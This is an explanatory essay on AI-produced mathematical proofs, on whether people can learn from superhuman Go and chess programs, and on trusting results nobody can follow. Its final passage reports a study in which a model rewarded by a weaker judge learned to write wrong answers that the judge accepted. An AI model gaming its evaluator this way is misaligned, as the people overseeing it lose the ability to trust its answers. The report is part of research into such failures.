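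Within a week it was clear that most of the 17 million lines had nothing to do with how hard the theorem is, so the number didn't measure how far Claude had gone beyond human understanding. The edition for human readers has four times as much code as the compact edition, because a proof can be hard to follow when its author has removed everything that a computer doesn't need.

Jay's estimate that 76,000 lines would come to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics relies on the joke about 250,000 pages. With Landymore's figure, the same calculation gives about 310 pages. Neither estimate is very reliable, because a line of very compact code probably takes more words to explain than a line of the longer original.

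### What people could explain by early December

The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki gives the best short description of the argument in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas that links each part of the proof to the Lean code. He divides the proof into one very hard estimate and two steps that mathematicians understand well.

The two easier steps go roughly like this. Each zero of the zeta function adds a kind of wave to the distribution of the primes, and a zero with a larger real part produces a wave that grows faster. If some zero had a real part of 0.7, its wave would grow like x⁰·⁷, and a certain weighted sum over the primes would sometimes rise far above x⁰·⁵. If we could show that the sum stays below a ceiling only slightly higher than x⁰·⁵ throughout some very long stretches of numbers, there could be no such zero, and the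 same reasoning would rule out every zero to the right of the line. Naskręcki's example of a stretch runs from ten thousand to a million, but the proof needs stretches arbitrarily far out.

The zeros on the left are easier. Apart from −2, −4 and so on, every zero has a partner, and their real parts add up to 1. A zero with a real part of 0.3 would need a partner with a real part of 0.7, which we have just ruled out. All the remaining zeros must therefore be on the line.

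The hard part is proving that the ceiling holds. Claude's argument uses *theta lifts*, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. It links them in chains of about √x lifts, or about a million when x is a trillion. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist, told Quanta Magazine that the argument uses most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

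Naskręcki had computers check separately that the hypothesis follows if the ceiling is assumed. The atlas links to the relevant code for the ceiling itself, but people have checked only some of those pieces individually. The atlas covers 107 named definitions and theorems, while the complete proof depends on nearly 1.5 million, many of which Lean generates automatically.

Rubinstein has written a much longer guide with the help of three AI systems, Claude, Codex and Gemini. The first version, dated the day after Alpöge's announcement, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. It covers only the zeta function and tries to explain the proof in the style of classical number theory. Rubinstein derives the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality that serves as the ceiling. He reduces this inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which he proves outright. Someone who works through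 all 265 pages will therefore see why the thirteen hypotheses imply the Riemann hypothesis, but will have to trust the Lean proof for the hypotheses themselves. Adriazola's account is shorter, at 73 pages, and presumably leaves even more of the detail to the Lean files or to existing literature.

Lean has checked the proof's code, but it hasn't checked the English explanations of the proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about the proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 for a famous problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI released a Lean proof and a written proof, and the three researchers showed that the two do not correspond. Alpöge avoided this problem by not releasing a written proof, but anybody who explains his proof afterwards can run into it, particularly if an AI drafts the explanation. A reader might find the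 explanation clear and convincing even though it doesn't describe what the code does.

By early December, mathematicians could explain why the ceiling implies the Riemann hypothesis, but apparently nobody had published a full human account of why the ceiling holds. By Hills's standard, this is some understanding but not much. Someone who understood why the ceiling holds could, for example, say how far the method extends and where it would fail. The theorems in the Lean files also cover Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that track the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, but they don't cover some more distant relatives, for which mathematicians expect similar hypotheses to be true. Alpöge thinks the method will extend to at least some of these.

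Expectations about how long this will take vary. Alpöge expected his argument to become much simpler almost at once, and the compact edition partly supports this. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought it would take years to distil the ideas. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how "digested" they were. The first came with a readable paper. The second came with a paper that had a clear strategy but needed rewriting. The Riemann proof came last, and he expected its digestion to "take some time".

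### A proof people could read

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that also claimed to prove the generalised hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI. According to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026), it took 12 years of work, and Masullo and Vakil had planned another year of editing and review. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on it.

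Within about eight hours, readers had told Vakil about problems they had found with the help of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that Masullo himself considers the draft far from ready. One of its steps turned out to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, meaning that each implies the other, so relying on that step without a separate proof amounts to assuming the hypothesis.

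A specialist could follow the ideas in Masullo's draft and perhaps learn a good deal from them, but wouldn't find out whether the hypothesis is true. Alpöge's files settle that question, but a specialist couldn't follow the ideas in them. If mathematicians could have only one of the two, some might still choose the draft.

### A counterexample anyone could check

Another AI result from 2026 was far easier to deal with. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that send each point to a new point by means of polynomials, which are formulas built by adding and multiplying. Here is one in two dimensions:

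(x, y) → (x + y², y)

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks small areas, or small volumes in three dimensions. For this map it is 1 everywhere, so the map bends the plane without changing any areas. Another polynomial map undoes it by subtracting y² from the first number. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, was that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it.

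By July 2026 someone using Anthropic's model Fable had found a map in three dimensions for which this fails. That also settles every higher dimension, because one can add more variables and leave them unchanged. To check the counterexample, one uses some algebra to work out the determinant and confirms that the map sends two different points to the same place. Such a map can't be undone, because there is no way to tell which point to go back to. Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. By the end of July he had published an explanation of it.

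This proof needed a digestion even though it was already readable. A student could have checked every step in an afternoon and still wondered why such a map exists or how anyone could have thought of it. A short proof is easier to digest than a long one, but people may still not see why the result is true.

### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think results like Alpöge's are not yet solutions. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check without understanding it, from an intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use. In *After Math* (2026), a guest post on Tao's blog about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, they argue that a genuine proof has to be both. In the past, the two nearly always came together, because no mathematician could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first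 having the ideas behind it. AI can now produce a logical proof that is not intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede compare the result to 42, the answer to life, the universe and everything that a computer gives in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

They don't think intelligibility is enough by itself. One of their examples is a major theorem by Thurston, whose insights were widely admired but whose proofs were incomplete. Two critics complained that it had become "a roadblock rather than an inspiration". Masullo's draft would presumably fail their test too.

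In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede also say that proofs are special because they give people a reason to believe something without relying on anyone's word. In principle, people can check every step for themselves.

In practice, that is often harder with a human proof than with Alpöge's. Hardly anyone can check a thousand-page proof alone, while anybody with a powerful enough computer can run a checker on the Lean files in a few minutes. De Toffoli and Duede could reply, correctly, that a person who runs a checker is still relying on the checker and hasn't seen for themselves that the theorem is true. But running a checker still gives a much stronger reason for belief than a colleague's word, which most mathematicians already accept for many of the theorems they use.

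For some purposes, checking is clearly enough. Since 1976 there has been a quick test for prime numbers that is guaranteed to work if the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions is true. To test a number n, the modern version does a short calculation for each whole number up to 2(ln n)², which is just under a million calculations when n has 300 digits. The Lean files remove the condition on the guarantee, and a programmer can rely on the test without knowing about theta lifts. The same goes for the many other results that mathematicians had proved by assuming the hypothesis.

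So "empty triumph" is too strong. It also seems odd to deny that the Lean files contain a proof, when each step follows from the ones before and the last step is the theorem. De Toffoli and Duede are more convincing about what mathematicians wanted from the problem. They quote the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to Navier–Stokes, as saying that proof matters because it "gives not only certitude, but also understanding". The people who certified the Riemann proof don't seem to disagree, as they end their statement by looking forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas.

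### Tao's case for rewarding digestion

Tao thinks that an undigested solution can do harm. In a series of posts on 3 September 2026, five days before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) used the Navier–Stokes problem as his example. He wrote that engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their fluid-flow calculations work, so an answer would hardly change what they do. In his view, the problem was valuable mainly because people might develop new ideas while trying to solve it. He feared that an AI would produce an answer in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances".

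An AI's answer to a famous problem can destroy the incentive to look for the ideas behind it. A young mathematician might once have spent ten years trying to solve such a problem and developed useful theory on the way. Once an AI has solved it, the fame and the prize are gone, but most of the theory is still missing. Explaining why the answer is right will then take much the same effort for a much smaller reward. Tao's remedy is to give credit for that work of digestion.

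He has also tried to show what such work could look like. *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026) invites people to use AI to explore recent arguments about the zeta function's relatives by applying them to an old problem about a "tenth discriminant". Mathematicians settled that problem in the 1960s, so nobody can win fame by finding the answer. The aim is to improve human understanding of mathematics rather than replace it.

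Mathematicians, programmers and Anthropic's own staff began to check, map, shorten and explain the Riemann proof without being offered a reward. But this was the most famous problem in mathematics, so Tao may still be right to worry about less famous ones. In October OpenAI had released 377 results at once, most of them from a single prompt, and Torres reports that by mid-November many had not yet been through even the last two of Buzzard's checks. If so few people have time to confirm such results, even fewer will have time to explain them. AI can help with the explaining, as it did for Rubinstein, but people still have to read what it writes and check whether it is right.

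### Which kind of reason was missing?

When Alpöge released his files, the reason the theorem is true was too long for anyone to hold in mind, and it still is. But the rewriting showed that much of this length was avoidable, and what remains increasingly looks like a reason that nobody has finished working out.

There is little sign that the proof needs concepts people can't form. In March 2026 Tao expected a proof to require either a new kind of mathematics or a link between fields that nobody had linked before. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that it needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can tell so far. Zador, who points out that he is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching further ahead than any human could. Such a search can find a long argument built from familiar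 ideas, and people can usually follow the argument once someone has laid it out, though it may be tedious. The theta lifts may also turn out to contain a new idea. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that this could be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's 37th move, which experts came to appreciate.

The theorem also seems to be true for a reason, since the last two steps already explain a good deal. The four-colour theorem is a better candidate for a fact whose shortest explanation is very long, because after fifty years of work its proof still requires checking 633 separate patterns. The Riemann proof might also stop shrinking at some point. But if Jay's rough figure of 1,300 pages is anywhere near right, the proof is already not much longer than the draft by Masullo that Conrad had spent months reading.

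## Can people be taught what superhuman machines know?

Go players have had ten years to learn from a machine that beat them, and chess players have had nearly thirty. By early December, mathematicians had had Claude's proof for about two weeks. Go and chess machines produce moves rather than proofs, so testing whether a person has learned something from them is fairly easy. A tester can set up a new position and ask the person for a move.

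### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, learned from human games and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Teachers had long warned against this because it lets the opponent take a lot of territory along the edge. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play there at about one in ten thousand.

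Players now usually explain the move by saying that AlphaGo gave up some territory at the side for strength in the centre, where the new stone worked well with others it already had. But Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) write in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people have yet to understand the general concept behind the move.

Both may be right. Players can know what the stone did for AlphaGo's position without knowing what pattern AlphaGo had recognised, or where else that pattern would matter. Explaining a move after seeing the rest of the game is also much easier than finding it. If players learned something from AlphaGo, they should play better in positions nobody has seen before.

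### Did the players understand or copy?

Lee said after the match that he wondered whether the moves he had known were the right ones. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, quote him at the start of a study of professional play before and after AlphaGo. They took more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game, and gave each position to KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any person. KataGo chose its own move, then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human one. With both chances as percentages, the score for the human move was

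quality = 100 − (chance with KataGo's move − chance with the player's move)

If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gave 52%, the player scored 97.

The quality of professional Go players' moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

Players also became more adventurous. For each game, the researchers found the first move at which the sequence of play differed from every earlier game on record, and subtracted that move's number from 60 to get a novelty score. A game that first differed at move 10 scored 50. The score jumped after AlphaGo, even though one would expect it to fall over time because each game leaves fewer sequences untried.

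The new moves got better too. Before AlphaGo, a new move was on average about 0.6 points worse than a familiar one. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.6 points and new ones by about 1.1, which nearly closed the gap. These amounts are small, but they add up because each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves.

Perhaps the players had simply memorised what the programs showed them. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

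- About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved in much the same way.
- Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games have left the records by move 21.
- It rose for moves played just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorised sequence would be no help.
- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the records, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that a copied move would no longer count as new. The jump in novelty hardly changed.

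These tests rule out the crudest kind of copying, but not every kind. Go programs usually show several good moves with a score for each, so a player who had memorised the second-best one would count as disagreeing with KataGo. Whole boards rarely repeat, but patterns in the corners do, and players can memorise those, although they still have to judge which pattern suits the rest of the board. Of the abilities on Hills's list, handling new cases is the hardest to fake, and professionals seem to have gained some of it. We can't tell from game records whether they could explain their moves.

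### How professionals train now

Reports from 2026, including a February feature in *MIT Technology Review* based on reporting at the Korea Baduk Association in Seoul, suggest that people often can't be taught what superhuman machines know. AI Productivity's *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves* reports that professionals now prepare by copying AI moves as closely as they can, and that their openings have become much more alike. Fanatical Futurist (2026) adds that players do this even when they don't understand the machine's thinking, and that nobody can compete professionally without AI. AI has also given more people access to good training, and more women are rising in the rankings as a result.

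Go programs are hard to learn from partly because they don't explain their moves. They show a move, a likely continuation and a number. One commenter on *how go players disempower themselves to ai* complains that they are bad partners for reviewing a game because they don't communicate off the board, and that their great strength makes this worse.

The world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, chooses the same move as KataGo 37.5% of the time, while professionals average 28.5%, according to Live in the Future. (The 40% in the study of older games covers only openings, so it isn't comparable.) In July 2026 he played KataGo in an official three-game match, with a handicap because people can no longer beat the best programs on equal terms. He lost the first game. He started the second with two extra stones on the board and won by four and a half points after nearly five hours (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서,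 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). Two days later he won the third by eleven and a half points. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits a strategy of taking territory and avoiding fights.

Live in the Future describes this as a victory for giving up imitation. That may romanticize the win, since a player who starts ahead has good reason to keep the game simple against any opponent. But he had to know what to play when he wasn't copying, so he had presumably learned more than a list of moves. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) presents the match as showing that people can learn to play better with AI's help. Shin et al.'s millions of moves are much better evidence for that than three games by one exceptional player.

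KataGo doesn't know everything that people know about Go, either. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against it by slowly encircling one of its groups of stones, a danger that a human opponent would have noticed quite easily. He had learned the trick from a program that had searched for KataGo's weaknesses.

### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

Go players have to guess the ideas behind a machine's moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas inside AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess only by playing against itself. They then tried to teach these ideas to people.

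AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests promising moves, with a search that explores what could follow. Each layer of the network turns the board position into a long list of numbers, called activations. In layer 19 the list has 16,384 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 16,384 dimensions. The researchers assumed that a concept is a direction in this space, and that the further a position lies in that direction, the more of the concept it has.

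To find a direction, they compared the line of play that the search chose with a line that it judged clearly worse. If AlphaZero was pursuing some idea in the good line, there should be more of that idea there than in the bad one. They therefore looked for a list of weights, v, such that

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

at each step. Here z⁺ is the list of activations in the good line and z⁻ is the list in the bad line. The dot means that one multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results.

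Suppose a layer had only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) in the good line and (2, 1, 4) in the bad one. The weights (0, 1, 0) would work because they give the good line a score of 5 and the bad line a score of 1. Many other weights would also work, and the researchers preferred the smallest, which tend to be almost all zeros. Sometimes a line is good because it avoids something, and then the good line must score lower than the bad one.

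The search for directions began with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because the disagreement probably came from something AlphaZero had learned late in its training. Many of the directions were still useless, either because they stood for things that every good player knows or because they fitted only a single position.

The researchers therefore tested whether another machine could learn from each direction. They collected positions in which AlphaZero's plan followed that direction. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. If the direction represented a real concept, this training should improve the student's choices in the unseen positions more than training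 on random positions from AlphaZero's games would. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the directions.

They also checked that the remaining concepts were new to people. Positions from grandmasters' games took up 7,857 independent directions in layer 19, while those from AlphaZero's games took up 8,269, about 5% more. So AlphaZero's games seem to contain something that human games don't. The researchers kept a concept only if they could always reconstruct it more accurately from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from the same number of directions in human games. This removed 27% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every thousand initial directions.

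Many of the rejected concepts were probably noise or already known, so their rejection doesn't show that people could never learn 98% of what AlphaZero knows. But the grandmasters saw only concepts that a machine had already learned from examples, so we can't learn much from the experiment about concepts that are harder to teach.

### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

The four grandmasters had all held a world title of some kind. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

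Each of them first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. Then they studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The published scores don't give names:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain (percentage points) |
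|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

(The paper gives the last gain as 6 points, but 7 out of 15 is about 9 points higher than 6 out of 16.) Together they went from 25% to 47%.

They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. On average, they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which seems too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for results this mixed. The gain is probably not just luck, but it is less certain than the paper suggests.

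A bigger problem is that the study describes no control group for the grandmasters, although some of the machine students trained on random positions for comparison. The grandmasters may have learned the particular concepts, or only that AlphaZero's answers are often strange, and so looked for stranger moves the second time. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players this good look for unusual moves anyway. Having a few more grandmasters study random AlphaZero positions instead would have helped to settle the question.

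In one of the puzzles, for example, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square near the middle of the board. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, where Black would chase it away with a pawn, and only then to e3. The detour looks pointless because the bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's pawn move weakens the shelter around the black king. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a terrible trade. That trade puts White ahead if Black has moved the pawn, and loses the game if not.

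Any good player can follow that explanation. It is harder to say what this puzzle has in common with others for the same concept. In one of those, White quietly repositions the queen and much later gives up a pawn near its own king. The researchers' best description is that AlphaZero exploits the opponent's weaknesses for longer-term goals, often by improving where its own pieces stand. They admit this may not capture the whole idea. Yet the grandmaster who studied this concept went from none out of four to two out of four. Unlike the boy whose house burned down, who had a reason he couldn't use, the grandmaster could apparently use the idea at least some of the time before anyone could put it properly into words.

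### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues think that a lack of words is a large part of the problem. Chess players can discuss a game quickly because they share terms like "fork" and "pin" that replace long descriptions. People have no such terms for what AlphaZero does, and borrowing familiar ones can mislead them. In 2017, for example, researchers at OpenAI found a single number inside a network that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new name, to remind people that it probably isn't quite what they mean by sentiment.

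The researchers also tried coining words that a language model can use. Such a model first turns each word into a list of numbers. The researchers added an invented word with its own list and adjusted only that list. They trained the word on pairs of better and worse answers until including it in a request produced more of the answers they wanted. They made one word that controls the length of an answer and another that makes answers more varied. They made a third for what the model itself treats as a good answer, so that people could ask for such answers and study them.

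Only the third word is meant to teach people something about the machine, but it gives them a name rather than an explanation. Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. Someone who asks for answers that are good by the machine's standard would still have to study many examples to learn that standard, as the grandmasters did.

A teacher can also be too far ahead of a student to teach them. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that learners can, with help, master things just beyond their present ability. Schut's team chose world champions because they were the people most likely to be close enough to AlphaZero to learn from it. If machines keep improving, fewer people may be close enough, unless teaching improves too.

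### Do capable machines come to think alike?

Hewitt and colleagues argue that this gap will not close by itself. It seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people, but they think it will probably widen as machines pull ahead. The main reason to think otherwise is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, AI models represent things in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even if they learn from different kinds of data, because the data all come from the same world.

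Researchers can test whether a vision model and a language model represent things similarly by giving one photographs and the other their captions. For each photograph, they list the ten others whose activations are most similar, do the same for its caption, and count how many photograph-caption pairs appear on both lists. If a harbour is close to a beach and a ferry in both models, and far from a kitchen, the two models represent harbours somewhat similarly. Huh and colleagues found that this similarity increased as language models got better.

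*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", and counts similarities with the human brain as part of it. But researchers disagree about what the models converge on, and even about how much they converge. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected the similarity scores for chance. Larger models still agreed more about close neighbours, but most of the growth in overall similarity disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction could have removed that growth because of how it treats the best match among many layers, so the question is still open. The results of *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) fall in between, with models increasingly agreeing about how things are connected, even across the whole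 collection, but much less about exact distances. Two underground maps can show the same connections in this way but put the stations at different distances.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a more sceptical study, compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The models were similar mostly in the layers that take in the question, before the model produces an answer, and were most alike on hard problems where reasoning failed. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a scale where 1 means identical, so a high score can mean that two models have a similar design.

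It can also mean that they learned from the same people. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so a model that groups things as we do may have learned this from us. AlphaZero is a better test because it never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) still found that many human chess concepts could be read from its activations.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, got a less encouraging result from a different chess program, which plays without searching ahead. They could often tell from its early layers, with 80 to 85% accuracy, whether a position involved a concept such as control of the centre. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had usually dropped to between 50 and 65%, not much better than guessing. Accuracy also fell in a version of chess that shuffles the starting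 positions of the pieces. They conclude that the deeper layers think like aliens. A more mundane explanation is that the last layers have to choose a move, and once the program has factored in control of the centre, it no longer needs to keep a record of it.

AlphaZero shares many chess concepts with people, so it is clearly not the wholly untranslatable mind that Davidson doubted could exist. Teaching can start from those shared concepts. It is harder to find out whether AlphaZero's other concepts are close to ours, because these tests compare a machine's concepts with human ones, and the concepts that would be most worth learning have no human counterpart yet.

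### Discoveries that nobody can read

Chess and Go are unusually good subjects for learning from a machine. The rules never change, the program can supply as many examples as anyone wants, and mistakes do no harm. *The Legibility Problem* (2026), an essay by Matthew Carter for Asimov Press, argues that science will be much harder to learn this way, because a powerful scientific AI could change the concepts people use to describe the world, as quantum mechanics did.

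Carter, a computational biologist, expects people to lose their place in research as they did in chess. For some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a person and a computer together could play better than either alone. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers. Carter writes that after AlphaZero, a human partner added nothing. He thinks AI scientists may come to work mainly with one another, in terms that suit them rather than people. Discoveries would then be lost in a mass of output that no human institution could read or use.

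Carter goes too far when he writes that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed." Millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin, though scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Carter himself mentions metformin, and points out that it came from a long series of human experiments, so people at least understood what they had found. But they could run those experiments without understanding why the drug worked, as long as they knew what it was supposed to do and how to test it. Similarly, Go players can play a move they don't understand because they know where to put the stone.

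People couldn't use an AI's discovery if they couldn't tell what the AI had found. Suppose an AI reports that a material will conduct electricity whenever some quantity is high enough, but the quantity has no human name, like the variables Lipson's program used for the campfire. An engineer could use this finding without understanding it, but only if the AI also provided a way to measure the quantity.

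Carter wants people to build archives for AI findings and systems that specialise in explaining them, which he calls a "translation layer". In a *Science* editorial quoted by Pettersen, Eric Horvitz and Robert West warn that without "sustained efforts to keep AI intelligible", people may come to depend on AI they do not understand. The chess study suggests that such efforts can work but take a lot of work. It took a team of researchers and four of the best players alive to transfer part of a few concepts, and the players still got about half of the new puzzles wrong.

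A translation layer might also produce explanations that sound good but teach nothing. Schut's team avoided that risk by giving the grandmasters only examples and then testing them on new positions. Researchers could run a similar test in science by giving an AI's explanations to one group of scientists and only its conclusions to another, then seeing which group better predicts the results of new experiments.

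## How can people know that something is true without following the reasons?

People who can't follow the reasons for a claim can sometimes trust its source and sometimes test the claim itself. Most of what anyone knows comes from trust. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles treated its moves as the right answers before they understood them, which was sensible because AlphaZero plays far better than they do. A programmer who relies on the Riemann hypothesis has a different reason to believe it, since several programs have checked every step of the proof.

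### Believing on someone else's evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He argues that these beliefs can be rational. If Ben has good reasons to believe that Ann has good reasons to believe something, then Ben has good reasons to believe it too.

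Ben's reasons for believing Ann's conclusion are about Ann. He may know that she trained for ten years and did the experiments, but this adds nothing to the case for her conclusion, which depends on what the experiments show. He may be unable to repeat the experiments, judge them or even understand them. Hardwig says he is in the same position with relativity, which he believes even though he could not master first-year calculus.

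Hardwig's main example is a 1983 experiment on short-lived "charmed" particles, reported in a three-and-a-half-page paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about as long. The teams went through more than two million photographs to find 47 of the events they wanted. Many of the authors could not have said how their colleagues got a given number in the paper, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody knew the result. Hardwig argues that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the group knows it and no single member does.

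He also says that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. In the particle experiment, at least one person had each piece. But when the Riemann proof came out, only programs had gone through all of it. If the chain has to end with a person, then the day after the release nobody knew that the hypothesis was true, which seems wrong. The chain has to end in evidence because trust can't create any, and the Lean files are evidence whether or not anyone has read them. People still need good reasons to trust the programs that checked the files, and they can't get those reasons from academic credentials, as they can with human experts.

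### Opaque processes and reliable ones

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave the standard definitions of opacity:

- A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a certain time if the person does not then know every element of it that matters to whether the result is justified.
- It is *essentially* epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

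An engineer who knows a computer's circuits could explain every step it takes to print "hello world", so that process isn't opaque to her. A climate simulation takes more steps than she could check in a lifetime. Humphreys calls such a process essentially opaque, because he thinks it is pointless to imagine people with unlimited memory and speed.

If people had to survey every step before they could justifiably believe a result, nobody would be justified in believing a climate simulation. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, avoid this conclusion with an idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. One good cup could be luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too. In the version for computers,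 which they call *computational reliabilism*, a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable. They list four sources of evidence for that:

- Verification and validation: researchers check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
- Robustness: they build several different models and see whether all of them give the same result.
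- History: they look at which methods have worked and which have failed.
- Expert knowledge, which is fairly weak evidence by itself.

Goldman thought a process only had to be reliable, even if no one could show that it was. Durán and Formanek also want researchers to have reasons to think it is reliable. Those reasons come from other methods, which must be reliable too, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends. The same problem arises with thermometers and eyesight, so it isn't specific to computers.

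In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the theory to machine learning and warns that high accuracy isn't always a good reason to believe a result. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people, with about 95% accuracy. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%. So the network had found some real difference between the two groups of photographs, perhaps in people's expressions or in how the pictures were chosen. Durán says the result still gives no good reason to believe that a stranger is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, which don't show in a face.

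He therefore wants evidence of how well a system fits with established science and how researchers have debated and replicated its results, as well as of its technical performance. This is good advice, but it works best where people already know a lot about the subject. People could dismiss the face classifier because they understand roughly what crime is, just as doctors could dismiss the asthma rule. If a machine's finding is far from anything people understand, they will have little to compare it with.

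### Is it testimony or an instrument reading?

The philosopher Miranda Fricker distinguishes a mere source of information, such as a thermometer, from an informant, who tells people things. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) applies this distinction to AI. People check only whether a thermometer is calibrated, but they also ask whether an informant is sincere, challenge what she says, and expect her to take it back if she was wrong.

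Many philosophers think that only someone who can take responsibility for a statement can testify. On that view, a language model's output isn't testimony, even if it sounds like testimony. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes such a model as inheriting the products of human testimony (the texts it learned from) without the standing of a person who testifies.

A thermometer's errors don't depend on who is reading it, but a language model can learn to make errors that a particular reader will miss. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its answer to be right. After a while, the rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the model had learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted.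 Calibration on one set of questions is poor protection against such errors.

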